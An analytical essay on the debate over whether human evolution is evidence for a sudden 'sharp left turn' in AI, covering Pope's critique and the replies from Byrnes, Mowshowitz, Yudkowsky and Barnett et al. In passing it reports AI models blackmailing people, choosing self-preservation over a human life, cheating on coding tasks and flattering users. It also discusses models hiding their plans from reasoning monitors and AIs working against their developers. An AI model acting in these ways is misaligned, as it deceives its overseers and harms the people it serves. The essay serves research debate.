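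The reader was right that reflection and deception could cause trouble without any store of wasted learning. But if culture caused the human jump, that jump is poor evidence that human-level intelligence sets off a sharp turn by itself, and Soares would need other support for the idea.

### Does the industry as a whole meet the conditions?

Steven Byrnes took Pope's list as a challenge and argued that the world could meet the conditions even if no single developer did. In his version, the inner optimizer is a new training run, which many companies start. The objective often leaves out human values because the aim is to predict text or do well on a benchmark, a standard test of ability. The outer optimizer is the competition between developers, who copy the methods that score best, while investors fund those methods. This competition has billions of times less optimization power than the training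 runs. Some developers also let a run finish before they test it thoroughly for safety.

Byrnes said his argument depended on two claims. The first was that people who were unconcerned about safety, or who failed to act on their concerns, would continue to have influence. He mentioned the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who dismisses the risk of extinction. The second was that one group's training run could produce important new abilities, for example through a better algorithm or through grokking, in which a network that has only memorised its examples suddenly learns the general rule.

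Pope wasn't worried by this version because he didn't expect any developer to suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times as much compute as every previous developer. He also pointed out that nobody wants AIs to share the "values" of this outer optimizer. An AI devoted to benchmark scores or to raising money would probably be bad, so it is good news if AIs fail to acquire those goals.

Byrnes asked whether the reply about compute was a straw man. He had named three ways a training run could produce a much better model, and he considered all of them far more plausible than a sudden 100,000-fold increase in compute. Pope agreed that jumps from such sources were more likely. He said his essay was mainly about whether evolution gave evidence for a sharp left turn, and that these jumps would still lack the human mechanism.

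Pope was right about the mechanism. Byrnes's version technically meets the conditions, but it leaves out the waste that made the human jump so large. AI developers publish papers, hire each other's staff and copy each other's methods, so the industry has had a culture from the beginning, and there will be no comparable jump when one training run can learn from the last. But Pope's answer about values dealt with only half of the problem, because an AI that doesn't care about benchmarks may not care about people either. He also agreed that other kinds of jump were more likely, which left Byrnes's main worry unanswered.

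### Would any comparison pass Pope's test?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI news, also responded to the essay after it won the prize. He thought Pope had made quite a leap from explaining one development in human history to banning evolution from the discussion. Forecasters often predict a new case from similar past ones. Mowshowitz argued that they would lose most or almost all of those past cases if they had to exclude every one whose mechanism they understood and which didn't apply directly to the new case. He didn't see Pope or other sceptics proposing this standard for anything else.

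Mowshowitz also went through the three conditions. He asked why the developer would have to create the inner optimizer deliberately, if it exists anyway. He found the figure of a billion arbitrary, and thought it would be enough for the inner process to be better at the relevant things. He also thought the outer process could supervise the inner one to any degree, as long as the supervision didn't work. For instance, reproduction has always limited culture, so a religious movement whose members were all celibate could only grow so large. But cultures now change quickly compared with human lifetimes, and far more people belong to cultures that are very bad at reproducing.

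He also disagreed about the cars. If a corporation had built the world's best cars and fitted them with landmines, he would consider this valuable evidence about whether corporations can be trusted to notice obvious dangers.

Pope replied that Mowshowitz had greatly misunderstood the essay. He said the three conditions applied only to a sharp left turn with the same cause as the human one, not to every way an AI could end up with bad goals. He also said that when he wrote that there was no reason to mention evolution, he had two patterns of argument in mind.

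One argument is that the human jump is evidence that AI will jump too. Let *G* be the claim that general features of optimization cause sharp left turns. As Pope understood Soares, the human jump was almost certain if *G* is true and almost impossible if *G* is false, so the jump is very strong evidence for *G*. Pope objected that the jump was almost certain even if *G* is false, because evolution had wasted so much learning. In that case, the jump is not evidence for or against *G*.

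The other pattern is to accept this and then try to rescue the comparison. Pope said people he talked to did this very often, for instance by saying that programmers, not gradient descent, play the part of evolution. He thought this failed for the same reason, since what leads programmers to choose a training method has nothing in common with how evolution came to "choose" one. He meant the story about the clowns to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. In his view, Mowshowitz had simply assumed that the clowns and ordinary car makers had some causes in common.

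Pope didn't claim that evolution and AI development have no causes in common. Both obey the laws of physics, for example. He recommended making a detailed causal model of each and working out what human history implies about the human model. Anything learned about a factor that appears in both models can then carry over to AI. When he did this, the results were trivial or obvious. He gave two examples:

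- More optimization produces more progress. For AI, this predicts that present trends will continue. For our ancestors, who could suddenly make use of about nine orders of magnitude more optimization, it predicts an enormous jump.
- Agents trained by reward do what they were trained to do. Pope thought this was false, but closer to the truth than most LessWrong users believed. For AI, it is reassuring. For humans, it predicts that people who grow up in different surroundings will behave differently, as they do.

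Pope also denied that his standard was unusual, arguing that most pairs of facts have no bearing on each other. He wrote, for example, that he can learn nothing about North Korea's nuclear weapons programme from the dust on his pillow.

A commenter supported Pope with the example of voting. Natural selection generally acts on individuals and not on groups, for reasons that biologists can state mathematically. Those reasons don't apply to an election in which voters choose between parties, because the groups are built into the system. The commenter thought it sensible to say that evolution is no guide to such an election. Mowshowitz agreed that most facts are unrelated, but thought that evolution and AI were nothing like dust and missiles. He pointed out that two things nearly always differ in some of their causes, even when one is useful evidence about the other.

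Pope has the better argument about the cars. Evolution has no foresight and doesn't make decisions, so it isn't evidence of whether AI companies are reckless. We can look at the companies themselves for that. But Mowshowitz made a good point about the word "deliberately". Evolution did nothing deliberately, so the condition makes the comparison with evolution looser. Pope presumably included it because a developer could hardly build such a lopsided system without noticing.

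One commenter defended the evolution analogy by comparing developers to evolution and training to a lifetime. The equivalent of culture would then be one generation of models preparing better training data for the next, which developers now routinely have models do. Models have improved quickly but, as Pope predicted, nothing like the human jump has followed.

### Is the human jump really no evidence at all?

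In his best argument, Mowshowitz imagined a world without the jump, where civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness. He thought it would be crazy for someone in that world to have the same expectations about AI as we do, so the difference between that world and ours must be evidence.

Pope thought such a world was practically impossible. If he found himself in it, he would have to discard almost everything he believed about how optimization produces abilities, and his forecast would depend on his new beliefs. Mowshowitz found the world less strange, and said he could write a novel set in one where people honoured those who maximised their genetic fitness. Another commenter warned that being able to write a story doesn't make it plausible.

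Both of them can be right, because evidence can be real but very weak. If the absence of a jump would count against *G*, then a jump must count in its favour. But someone who was already 99% sure there would be a jump learns almost nothing about *G* from seeing one.

The size of the effect depends on how likely the jump was without *G*. Call that probability *q*, and suppose for simplicity that the jump was certain if *G* is true. Seeing it multiplies the odds of *G* by 1/*q*:

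| *q* | Odds of *G* multiplied by | A 10% belief in *G* becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 53% |

Pope's title says that evolution provides no evidence, which is true only if *q* is exactly 1. A value of exactly 1 is hard to defend, since biologists still disagree about what started the human jump. But his argument about wasted learning is good enough to make a very low *q* unreasonable too. If *q* is between about 0.5 and 1, the human jump should make a sharp left turn seem slightly more likely, but no forecast should depend on it much.

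Mowshowitz came close to this view. He agreed that if enough separate causes had made the jump inevitable, people should discuss those causes instead of citing the jump. But he thought evolution remained useful because the mechanisms weren't obvious to most people until they saw the result. He also accepted that he had read the ban more broadly than Pope intended, although he didn't see how else to read it. This is understandable, since Pope had ended the sentence with "not for anything".

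### Do reasoning models meet the three conditions?

Pope wrote the essay before developers released models trained to reason at length. These models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model typically attempts a problem many times and the attempts that reach a correct answer earn a reward.

LessWrong users reviewed the essay for the site's Annual Review at the end of 2024. One user asked a reviewer whether this kind of training should move people partly back towards the evolution analogy, because the user thought that extremely long chains of thought on hard problems pretty much met Pope's conditions.

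The reviewer saw two differences. Training can update a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its offspring's genes. Developers also don't reset the model after each long chain of thought, so it keeps the representations of human values it already had. The reviewer wasn't sure whether a lifetime should correspond to one chain or to all the chains in a training run, but thought the first difference held either way.

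The usual training method shows what that difference amounts to. Suppose a model writes the steps *y*₁, *y*₂, …, *y*ₙ and receives a reward *R* for its final answer. In the simplest version, its weights change by:

η*R* × [∇log *p*(*y*₁) + ∇log *p*(*y*₂) + … + ∇log *p*(*y*ₙ)]

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the model assigned to a step given everything before it, and η sets the size of the change. A positive reward makes every step in the chain more likely, and a negative one makes every step less likely. Gradient descent therefore acts directly on the reasoning, whereas natural selection can't act directly on a thought. But every step gets the same *R*, so if the model reached the right answer by cheating, training reinforces the cheating too.

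Developers could prevent this by judging the reasoning as well as the answer, a kind of supervision that evolution lacked. The reviewer considered judging the reasoning a bad idea, whatever evolution may show. Many alignment researchers agree, because a model punished for what it writes may learn to hide its plans instead of changing them.

The reviewer expected even this option to disappear, because human language isn't the best medium for every problem. *Worries about latent reasoning in LLMs* discusses a method called COCONUT, short for "chain of continuous thought". A language model normally turns its internal state into a word and reads that word back. COCONUT instead uses the state itself as the next step of the reasoning. Gradient descent could still adjust the weights that produce such thoughts, so this difference from evolution would remain, but human supervisors could no longer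 read the thoughts.

Reasoning models are furthest from meeting the condition about optimization power. Pope advised anyone who suspected they had built an evolution-style inner optimizer to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the outer optimizer does. A reasoning model's weights don't change during a chain of thought. Even if we count each token (a word or part of a word) as an update, a model that writes 100 tokens a second would need almost four months to produce a billion of them, and training couldn't change the weights until it had finished.

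They are most alike in their objectives. A reward for correct answers doesn't include human values. The model already represents those values, which offers some protection, but long training on something else might weaken whatever influence they had.

Reasoning models have also weakened one of the older contrasts with evolution. According to *Why mesa optimization is less likely under gradient descent*, evolution favors general-purpose inner optimizers much more strongly than gradient descent does. A random mutation can help at any point in an animal's lifetime, while gradient descent calculates which changes would help on each training example and averages them over a large batch. The contrast was clearest when each example was a piece of text to predict. A reasoning model may work for a long time before it gets any reward, which is a little more like a lifetime.

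People disagree about how much this training contributes to what models can do. Byrnes discussed the question with the podcaster Liron Shapira in a 2026 interview, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, and Shapira's heading for that part describes such training as a "thin layer" of real intelligence. If the layer is thin, most of what a model knows still comes from human text, and the comparison with an animal that learns from reward is loose. The comparison will get closer as developers put more compute into reinforcement learning. But that matters more for what goals a model might acquire than for Pope's explanation of the human jump, which was about learning that was lost with each generation.

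### What is left of the ban?

Pope's narrow claim holds up well. Nobody in these exchanges found anywhere near as much wasted learning in AI development as there was in human evolution. If that waste caused the human jump, there is no reason to expect AI to jump in the same way.

The ban on mentioning evolution is harder to justify, and Pope didn't entirely need it. He willingly drew lessons from human brains. For example, he told Mowshowitz that much more efficient designs must be possible because brains learn from far less data than GPT-4 did. We know AI has this room to improve only because evolution produced a brain. Pope would say that the evidence comes from the brain, not from the process that made it. That distinction is fair, but critics who worry about a sudden improvement in learning can use the same fact.

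Evolution can also suggest what to look for. Pope's advice about finding a part that updates a billion times too often is a practical test that he got by thinking about what was peculiar about evolution. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* similarly proposes to treat the debate as a set of questions about one property of learning systems, "optimization slack", instead of a clash between analogies.

Most people still compare AI training to evolution. In a late 2026 interview by Mounk, *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us*, the writer Robert Wright explained why training a language model resembles evolution as much as it resembles learning. He wanted to show how engineers could build something like a mind without understanding one. Pope's objection to using evolution in forecasts doesn't apply to that use.

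The most useful question to take from evolution is whether AI systems now learn a lot that they then lose. One reader of Pope's essay thought they didn't, because developers used the vast majority of their compute for training rather than for running finished models. The reader sensibly added "at least currently", since models now do long pieces of work for very large numbers of people, and much of what they figure out along the way is never stored in their weights. If developers used ten times as much compute to run a model as to train it, and could keep everything it learned, the ratio above would give an 11-fold speed-up. That would greatly change the pace of AI progress, but it is about 10,000 times smaller than the jump Pope calculated for culture.

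## How far did Yudkowsky answer?

Yudkowsky directly answered one of Pope's objections, about whether AI systems keep learning while people use them. He wrote three short comments under *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* in March 2023. None of them discussed evolution, the subject Pope most wanted him to address.

### Three short comments

In his first comment, Yudkowsky called the post "kinda long". He asked Pope which part was strongest, so that if he had time he could test it as a sample of the rest. He also agreed with a reader who wondered why Pope had responded to a podcast.

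Pope chose his objection about self-improvement, where he was "pretty sure" Yudkowsky was "just wrong". He added that he would be most interested in a reply to his section on evolution, though it was much longer, and left the choice to Yudkowsky.

The objection concerned an aside about Go. After telling the podcast's hosts how fast Go programs overtook people, Yudkowsky had added that the programs didn't improve themselves, or even get smarter as they ran, the way people do over their lifetimes. Pope had answered that models do get smarter as developers train them, becoming better both at the task and at learning. He cited research in which researchers gave several language models the same small set of examples. Models with little earlier training memorised the examples or picked up shallow shortcuts, while those with more training generalised more broadly.

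Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood him. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone runs a copy of it. GPT-4 came out three weeks after the podcast, so he was using it to illustrate a general point. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him, which surprised him because he had read a great deal of Yudkowsky's work. He thanked Yudkowsky and added the correction to his post. He later found the same idea in Yudkowsky's debate with Scott Alexander, which describes human brains as starting with 7.5 megabytes of information from evolution and then doing "runtime learning" on terabytes of experience.

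Yudkowsky was right about what he had meant. His remark on the podcast contrasts evolving people with running them over their lifetimes, which doesn't fit Pope's first reading. Pope's mistake is understandable because he compares training an AI to a person growing up, which makes training the model's "lifetime", whereas Yudkowsky compares training to evolution, so the lifetime begins when training ends. The two men misunderstood each other because they disagreed about whether training resembles evolution, and Yudkowsky did not resolve that disagreement.

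### Does it matter that a model doesn't learn while it runs?

A language model's answer depends on its weights, *w*, and on the text in front of it, *c*, which engineers call its context:

answer = *f*(*w*, *c*)

Training changes *w*. When someone uses the finished model, *w* normally stays fixed and only *c* grows. The model can still learn in a limited sense from whatever is in the context, which is called in-context learning. Pope noted that models can pick up a task from instructions, write a plan for a program and then follow it, and even learn to classify images this way. What the model learns this way is lost with the context unless somebody saves it, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

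Pope took Yudkowsky's corrected remark to imply that AI could advance much more suddenly once it overcame this limitation. He thought that was wrong too, because the limitation is mostly a choice by developers. They usually separate learning into three stages: the AI attempts a large batch of problems, something scores the attempts, and the weights change only afterwards. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without human games, updated only after it had played a batch of games and found out which it had won, so it learned nothing during a game.

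DeepMind could instead have used the method Pope suggested, which was to give AlphaGo Zero many half-finished games, have it make one move in each, estimate how good each move was, and update the program straight away. It would then have learned continuously as it played. But DeepMind would also have had to train something to judge single moves, whereas much of the point of AlphaGo Zero was that it could become strong from wins and losses alone.

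OpenAI could similarly update GPT-4 during a conversation. Pope said this would be expensive and complicated, and would let malicious users corrupt the model with bad data. OpenAI was already learning from use, but more slowly. ChatGPT had become much harder to jailbreak after the company trained it against the tricks people had tried.

His best evidence was that some researchers do build systems that learn continuously, and that these systems are not massively more efficient with data. The mathematics of gradient descent suggests why. With a batch of *N* problems, engineers change the weights once:

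*w*(new) = *w* − (η/*N*) × [∇L₁(*w*) + ∇L₂(*w*) + … + ∇L_N(*w*)]

If they instead take a step of size η/*N* after each problem, they add up almost the same *N* terms. The terms differ only because earlier problems have already shifted the weights a little before each new slope is calculated. When the steps are small, both procedures produce nearly the same weights, so learning continuously doesn't get much more out of the same data.

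It can change which data the learner gets, though. A person who discovers in the morning that a method doesn't work can spend the afternoon on a better one, while a model trained in batches makes the same mistake in every attempt and is corrected only at the end of the batch. This hardly matters in a short game, but it could matter a lot over a month of research. In-context learning partly makes up for this if the useful lessons fit in the context and the model uses them well.

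Pope concluded that AIs were worse than people at continual learning, but that the difference was one of degree, not kind. He expected steady progress and saw no untapped source of capability that might suddenly take AI past human ability. He was right that nothing prevents current systems from learning this way, but a difference of degree doesn't imply that closing the gap would have a small effect. The difference between early aircraft's short hops and a flight across the Atlantic is also one of degree. AI also has an advantage that people lack, because developers could in principle combine what many copies learn. A million copies that each worked for one hour would together have about 114 years of experience.

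Another known technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. When a network learns something new, the changes to its weights tend to damage what it learned before. Mixing many kinds of examples in each batch helps prevent this, but a system that learns from one conversation at a time lacks that protection.

In 2026, it still seems that developers usually leave a model's weights unchanged while it works, even on long tasks. The model records its findings in its context or in notes to itself, and developers make lasting improvements later through more training. Reasoning models do get better answers by working longer, so in one sense a model now becomes smarter during a run, but it doesn't carry the gain into the next one. The sudden jump that Pope rejected hasn't happened. This supports him only mildly, because nobody has yet shown what a leading model would do if it could learn on the job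 as well as a person can. Progress so far does show that AI could go a very long way without this ability, which Yudkowsky's remark might have led a listener to doubt.

### Did Pope deserve a fuller answer?

Many readers were more interested in Yudkowsky's manners than in AlphaGo Zero. A user called iceman found the first comment "enraging". People worried about AI often complain that sceptics don't engage with their ideas, and Pope had engaged with them in detail. Others found it funny that Yudkowsky, who writes long posts himself, objected to the length of this one. One reader who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with him about the danger was so disappointed that they slightly lowered their estimate of the probability of doom. That was an overreaction, since a busy man's failure to answer a long post is very weak evidence about AI.

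The harshest critic said Yudkowsky was "not allowed" to tell people to read lengthy articles before they argued with him and then dismiss someone who had read them. The critic said he also couldn't advocate policies that might raise the risk of war, even nuclear war, and then ignore careful arguments that those policies were unnecessary.

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that he had already debated critics at length, in a published series of conversations with Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo, Rohin Shah and others who knew the subject well. Those conversations hadn't changed his mind, and the defenders thought one more critic was unlikely to. Another commenter pointed out that refusing to answer every serious criticism is very different from refusing to engage with serious critics, and that asking for someone's best point is different from both.

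Some readers thought Yudkowsky should have asked his question privately. Others preferred it in public, because readers could then see that Pope had chosen the point himself. If Yudkowsky had chosen it, people might have suspected him of looking for the weakest one. Someone also proposed that he let a prediction market decide whether the post was worth reading, and somebody set one up. A reader objected that even if Yudkowsky was certain to disagree, the forum would benefit from hearing why.

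The earlier debates are good evidence that Yudkowsky was willing to argue, but he couldn't have answered Pope's case against the evolution analogy in them, because Pope hadn't published it yet. One critic also complained that Yudkowsky ignored encouraging new results, citing a method that trains a language model on human preferences from the start instead of adding them at the end. This critic argued that such a model can't influence its own training data, and that more data would make it steadily better aligned. A sceptic replied that the results concerned what language models write, and that it was an extremely strong claim to say they showed how to align an AI to any goal. Someone who made a similar case for the method elsewhere in the thread later withdrew most of it.

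Yudkowsky then wrote that he was still surprised that anyone would choose to engage with an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience. He said that anyone who wanted to address his ideas should pick one item from *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* and answer that. Pope replied that he had done this in his 2022 post, which answers item 16, Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution about goals. Yudkowsky didn't respond in the thread.

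In a long comment, one reader saw the podcast complaint differently and thought Yudkowsky had mistaken Pope's reply for a request for a private debate. In the commenter's view, Yudkowsky had gone on a podcast to influence the public, and Pope was addressing the same public about the same claims, so Pope didn't need a reply from him. The commenter thought Yudkowsky would have been wiser to say nothing than to comment only briefly and suggest that the discussion wasn't worth his time.

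Sampling one point is a reasonable way to deal with a 9,000-word criticism, and the result counted against Pope. He had misread the remark he felt surest about, and other commenters found that he had also misread the strawberry task and the definition of superintelligence. Yudkowsky had some reason to expect more misreadings. But Pope had first made his argument about evolution against the written text of item 16, so checking how well he understood off-the-cuff podcast remarks doesn't test that argument.

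Reading Yudkowsky's other work doesn't fully substitute for an answer either. In another discussion, a defender said that people who wanted to know how he would approach alignment could read the more than one million words he had published. Another user asked whether anyone had read them all and could now say how he would approach it, and noted that even someone who had been a MIRI researcher for about eight years seemed to have misunderstood a major part of his thinking.

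The question came up again in April 2026, in the comments on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*. By then MIRI was campaigning for an international treaty to stop AI development. One commenter argued that MIRI would need to persuade technical experts both that the risk was real and that stopping indefinitely was better than continuing and trying hard to solve alignment. The commenter added that if researchers at AI companies were as deluded as MIRI thought, MIRI should be able to crush them in a technical debate, but that outsiders such as Ryan Greenblatt and Steven Byrnes seemed to be doing better at this. Yudkowsky didn't owe Pope a reply, but he needs to persuade people who find arguments like Pope's convincing, and that is a better reason to answer critics than the complaints about rudeness.

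Participants also disagreed about what the earlier debates had proved. One claimed that Yudkowsky was surrounded by people who had predicted the course of AI pretty precisely and had cited those predictions when they disagreed with him. Another thought this was true only of Christiano, and that even he was only slightly ahead of Yudkowsky and had made mistakes of his own. A third objected that several people had shared Christiano's view at the time. The second accepted this but still thought "precisely" was too strong.

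### What came later

Yudkowsky seems never to have written a longer reply to Pope, but he kept using the evolution argument. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2023, he gave a version of Soares's example of the child who no longer has DNA. The example shows that people don't value their genes as such, which Pope had never denied.

Yudkowsky came closest to answering in an argument with Nora Belrose, who wrote the essay *AI is easy to control* with Pope in late 2023. Belrose said neural networks were about as likely to contain alien minds as a gas at a steady temperature was to produce a working brain by chance. Yudkowsky replied by asking how anyone could think that a brain that was erased, then trained only to predict the next word spoken by nice people, would end up nice inside. A commenter on the newsletter *AI #47* quoted the exchange and thought that Belrose, Yudkowsky and Andrew Critch,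 another researcher who had joined in, were all overconfident.

Yudkowsky's question is relevant to Pope's argument because it is about what a single brain would learn, which is the comparison Pope prefers to the one with evolution. An actor who plays a kind person has to know how kind people talk but needn't be kind, and the same might be true of a system that only predicts. Pope would answer that people don't acquire their values through prediction alone, and that developers also reward the model for how it behaves. The example therefore shows that the prediction stage can't guarantee good values on its own, but it doesn't show what the whole training process produces.

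Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, replied to Pope and Belrose's essay in December 2023 with *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, after only skimming the essay. Pope and Belrose had called AIs "white boxes", meaning that engineers have full access to their insides. Soares objected that having the weights is very different from understanding them. He thought researchers could probably work out what goes on inside an AI but were making slow progress. He also thought a serious mistake would kill everyone before researchers could retrain the system and try again.

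Pope skimmed the reply in turn and answered even more briefly. He said that Soares had missed his point, which was that a white-box method controls a system better than a black-box method even if the engineer has no idea how the system works. The argument, he said, had almost nothing to do with understanding. He added that evolution analogies were bad because many specific differences between evolution and AI training lead to predictably different results.

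Gradient descent calculates how each of a network's *n* weights affects the error in a single backward pass. An engineer who could see only the network's score would have to change each weight separately, which takes *n* + 1 measurements. Natural selection is more like the engineer's method, because it depends only on how many descendants an organism leaves. Gradient descent therefore gives AI developers much finer control over behaviour in training. But it only shows them how to reduce the error, and a network with the wrong goal may make no errors until conditions change. Pope's point about control and Soares's point about understanding are both right, and neither rebuts the other.

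Byrnes wrote the more careful reply, in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose had put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes was much more pessimistic but was glad to see a substantive argument. A reader of Soares's *Quick takes* asked for a proper dialogue between the two camps, because hundreds of people's career decisions depended on thinking clearly about these questions.

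### Evolution in the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares had a better opportunity to answer Pope in their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* says the book's central claim is that AI companies are trying to build AI that is smarter than humans at everything, and that success would mean the end of life on Earth. Some readers seem to have thought Pope's objections still applied, since the announcement for a San Diego book club on the book linked to his 2023 post.

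The most detailed criticism of the book's evolution argument came from Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a financial interest in the book being wrong. By their account, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could easily have predicted that humans would evolve to enjoy ice cream, or that peacocks would evolve huge, colourful tails, and that it will be just as hard to predict what an AI trained by gradient descent will do once it has more power. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly different from ours, however its developers train it.

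This version of the argument avoids one of Pope's objections, that people couldn't have evolved to value genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. The missing concept doesn't matter if the claim is only that the results of a long search are hard to foresee. The peacock is a good example because it involves no concepts. Peahens preferred showy males, so large tails spread even though they make it harder to escape from a tiger.

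It doesn't avoid Pope's main objection. An observer who knew only that natural selection favours reproduction could hardly have predicted ice cream. But Pope had pointed out that someone who saw which foods triggered a child's reward circuits could predict it easily. AI developers, who choose the data and see the rewards, have much more of that kind of information than the observer of evolution did. To answer this, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to show that AI goals remain unpredictable even to people who know all that, but in the passages Barnett and colleagues quote, they only assert this. Another reviewer, who found the book's reasoning better than some of Yudkowsky's earlier work, complained that the book relied heavily on the evolution analogy and mostly didn't address how evolution differs from reinforcement learning.

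Barnett and colleagues make essentially Pope's argument in other words. Evolution, they write, is like training an algorithm that then trains a network. In symbols, a developer adjusts the weights *w* to make an error small, while evolution adjusts a genome *g* to make fitness large after a learning process *A* has worked on a lifetime of experience *D*:

- developer: choose *w* to minimise L(*w*)
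- evolution: choose *g* to maximise F(*A*(*g*, *D*))

Evolution has no control over *D* and can put very little information into *g*. Yudkowsky's own figures from his debate with Alexander illustrate this, since one terabyte of experience is more than 130,000 times as much as 7.5 megabytes. So it is unsurprising that people's eventual goals are hard to predict from the genome's "objective". That difficulty tells us little about how predictable a network is when we know its training data and objective.

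The contrast is less sharp than the symbols suggest, because developers who use a learned reward function also shape the network indirectly. The network can pick up any mistakes in the rewards that the developers miss.

Barnett and colleagues also compare training to raising a child. If you raise someone in a culture that considers it immoral to lend money at interest, they argue, you can confidently predict that the person will think so too. They conclude that you do get what you train for. The example supports Pope's view that what people learn in one lifetime is a better guide to AI than evolution is, but it shows less than Barnett and colleagues claim. Medieval Christians learned that charging interest was a sin, but merchants and bankers still devised contracts that disguised it. The teaching reliably shaped what people said they believed, but it shaped their behavior less reliably when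 there was money to be made. A child also has the same human reward circuits as its teachers, and nobody knows how much the result depends on that.

### Are the failures alien or human?

Barnett and colleagues' other main complaint is that the book contains almost no evidence about real AI systems. By their count, the chapter that presents the book's main argument for misalignment has roughly 800 words of dialogue between two aliens watching Earth and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company that trains an AI called Mink, but practically no experimental research.

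The online supplement does offer some evidence. It lists six kinds of misbehaviour that Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to "alien drives":

- Claude Opus 4 blackmailed people, schemed, wrote self-spreading programs and left messages for itself.
- Several models chose to let a person die to preserve themselves, in a scenario that Anthropic had made up.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks.
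- Grok made wildly antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT became extremely flattering after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis and suicide.

Barnett and colleagues answer that all of this is human behaviour, since Hitler was a person and people cheat, flatter and blackmail. They think the list fits a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives, and add that such behaviour is rare.

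Barnett and colleagues are right that the list isn't evidence of alien minds. But it is awkward for their own slogan, because none of these companies was trying to build a blackmailer or a flatterer. In an important sense, the companies didn't get what they trained for. Barnett and colleagues could reply that the companies got what was in the data, since human writing is full of blackmail and flattery. That makes the failures easier to understand, but a very powerful AI with ordinary human faults could still do enormous harm. They anticipate this point and reply that Yudkowsky and Soares seem willing to make people more intelligent, so they should also accept superintelligent AIs that are morally similar to people. But the similarity would have to include the restraint that most people show, and a list of failures can't establish whether it does.

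The two sides also disagree about whether good behaviour is evidence of good motives. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI's friendliness is very weak evidence about its real motives, because developers trained it repeatedly until it acted friendly. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning would make any kindness suspicious. In their example, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe so without specific evidence. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because we know a lot about coworkers in general, and nobody selected this one from millions of candidates for looking generous.

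Barnett and colleagues have a better case when they say that the theory can explain any result. If misbehaviour counts in favour of the theory, its absence has to count against it. Suppose a list of failures like the one above had a 90% chance of turning up if AIs have alien drives, and a 60% chance if they don't. Finding the list multiplies the odds of alien drives by 1.5 (0.9/0.6). Looking hard and finding nothing would have divided them by 4 (0.1/0.4). Yudkowsky explained this rule in a 2007 essay. Under it, he can treat friendly conversations as weak evidence, but he can't dismiss them entirely while counting every failure. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, similarly thought the book's biggest weakness was that its authors didn't change their minds in response to new evidence, and noted that a younger Yudkowsky had warned against this.

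Barnett and colleagues add that Yudkowsky and Soares never predicted that AIs with today's command of language would be so easy to make friendly. Yudkowsky could answer that he told the Bankless hosts that aligning an AI with basic morality wasn't difficult, and that he was worried about harder tasks. But he said this after ChatGPT had appeared, so it doesn't show that he had predicted it.

### Is there only one try?

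The book also repeats Yudkowsky's argument that nobody can learn alignment by trial and error, an argument that doesn't depend on evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into a time before AI is strong enough to kill everyone, when engineers can test their ideas, and a time after, when the ideas have to work.

Barnett and colleagues doubt the division will be so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is powerful enough to resist being shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend time in the same position, where people can notice problems and fix them. They also say language models became much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 without a single solution to alignment, because OpenAI released them, observed what went wrong and corrected it. Yudkowsky and Soares had answered a related objection by comparing AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their owners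 once they mature, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues object to the comparison because nobody knows anything about raising dragons.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes a similar case for gradual correction, arguing that methods that worked on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4 as long as developers can handle each small step from one version to the next. A commenter replied that this stops being safe once the system has a reason and the ability to work against its developers, because the developers would then be relying on it to do nothing drastic before they had updated their defences.

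Another commenter, writing under *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, thought the trend was already unfavourable. This reader argued that Anthropic's own published assessments gave less assurance about each new model, because the company's tests depend partly on models being too weak to hide bad intentions. If that is right, the record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is a poor guide to later models. Pope's objections don't settle this dispute, because evolution provides no evidence about whether developers would detect a wrong goal in time.

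## Can the sharp left turn be defended without evolution?

In his April essay, Pope rejected human evolution as evidence for a sharp left turn, but he still thought a fast takeoff was possible and described two ways it could happen. People who expect a sharp left turn can also drop the analogy to evolution and argue from how AI systems learn.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff

One route was AIs doing AI research. Better AIs would help build still better ones, and Pope expected progress to speed up sharply around the time AIs contributed more to the research than people did. The other was AIs looking for training data that would give them useful abilities. To improve at bioengineering, for instance, an AI might gather and analyse biological data far faster than human scientists could.

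Pope didn't think prehistory was a guide to either. People have never been able to redesign their own brains, so our ancestors had nothing like AIs improving AIs. An AI that seeks its own data is more like human culture, because what one generation produces becomes the next one's lessons, but it wouldn't release a huge store of wasted learning. He therefore expected four differences from the human jump:

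- Takeoff would be less abrupt, because neither route suddenly sets loose a learning process that is orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.
- It would be easier to navigate, because developers can already experiment on both routes with existing systems.
- Abilities would spread less widely. Pope thought humans became good at so many things because science kept extending what they could learn from, and that AIs would also need new data for new fields.
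- Alignment techniques would mostly keep working.

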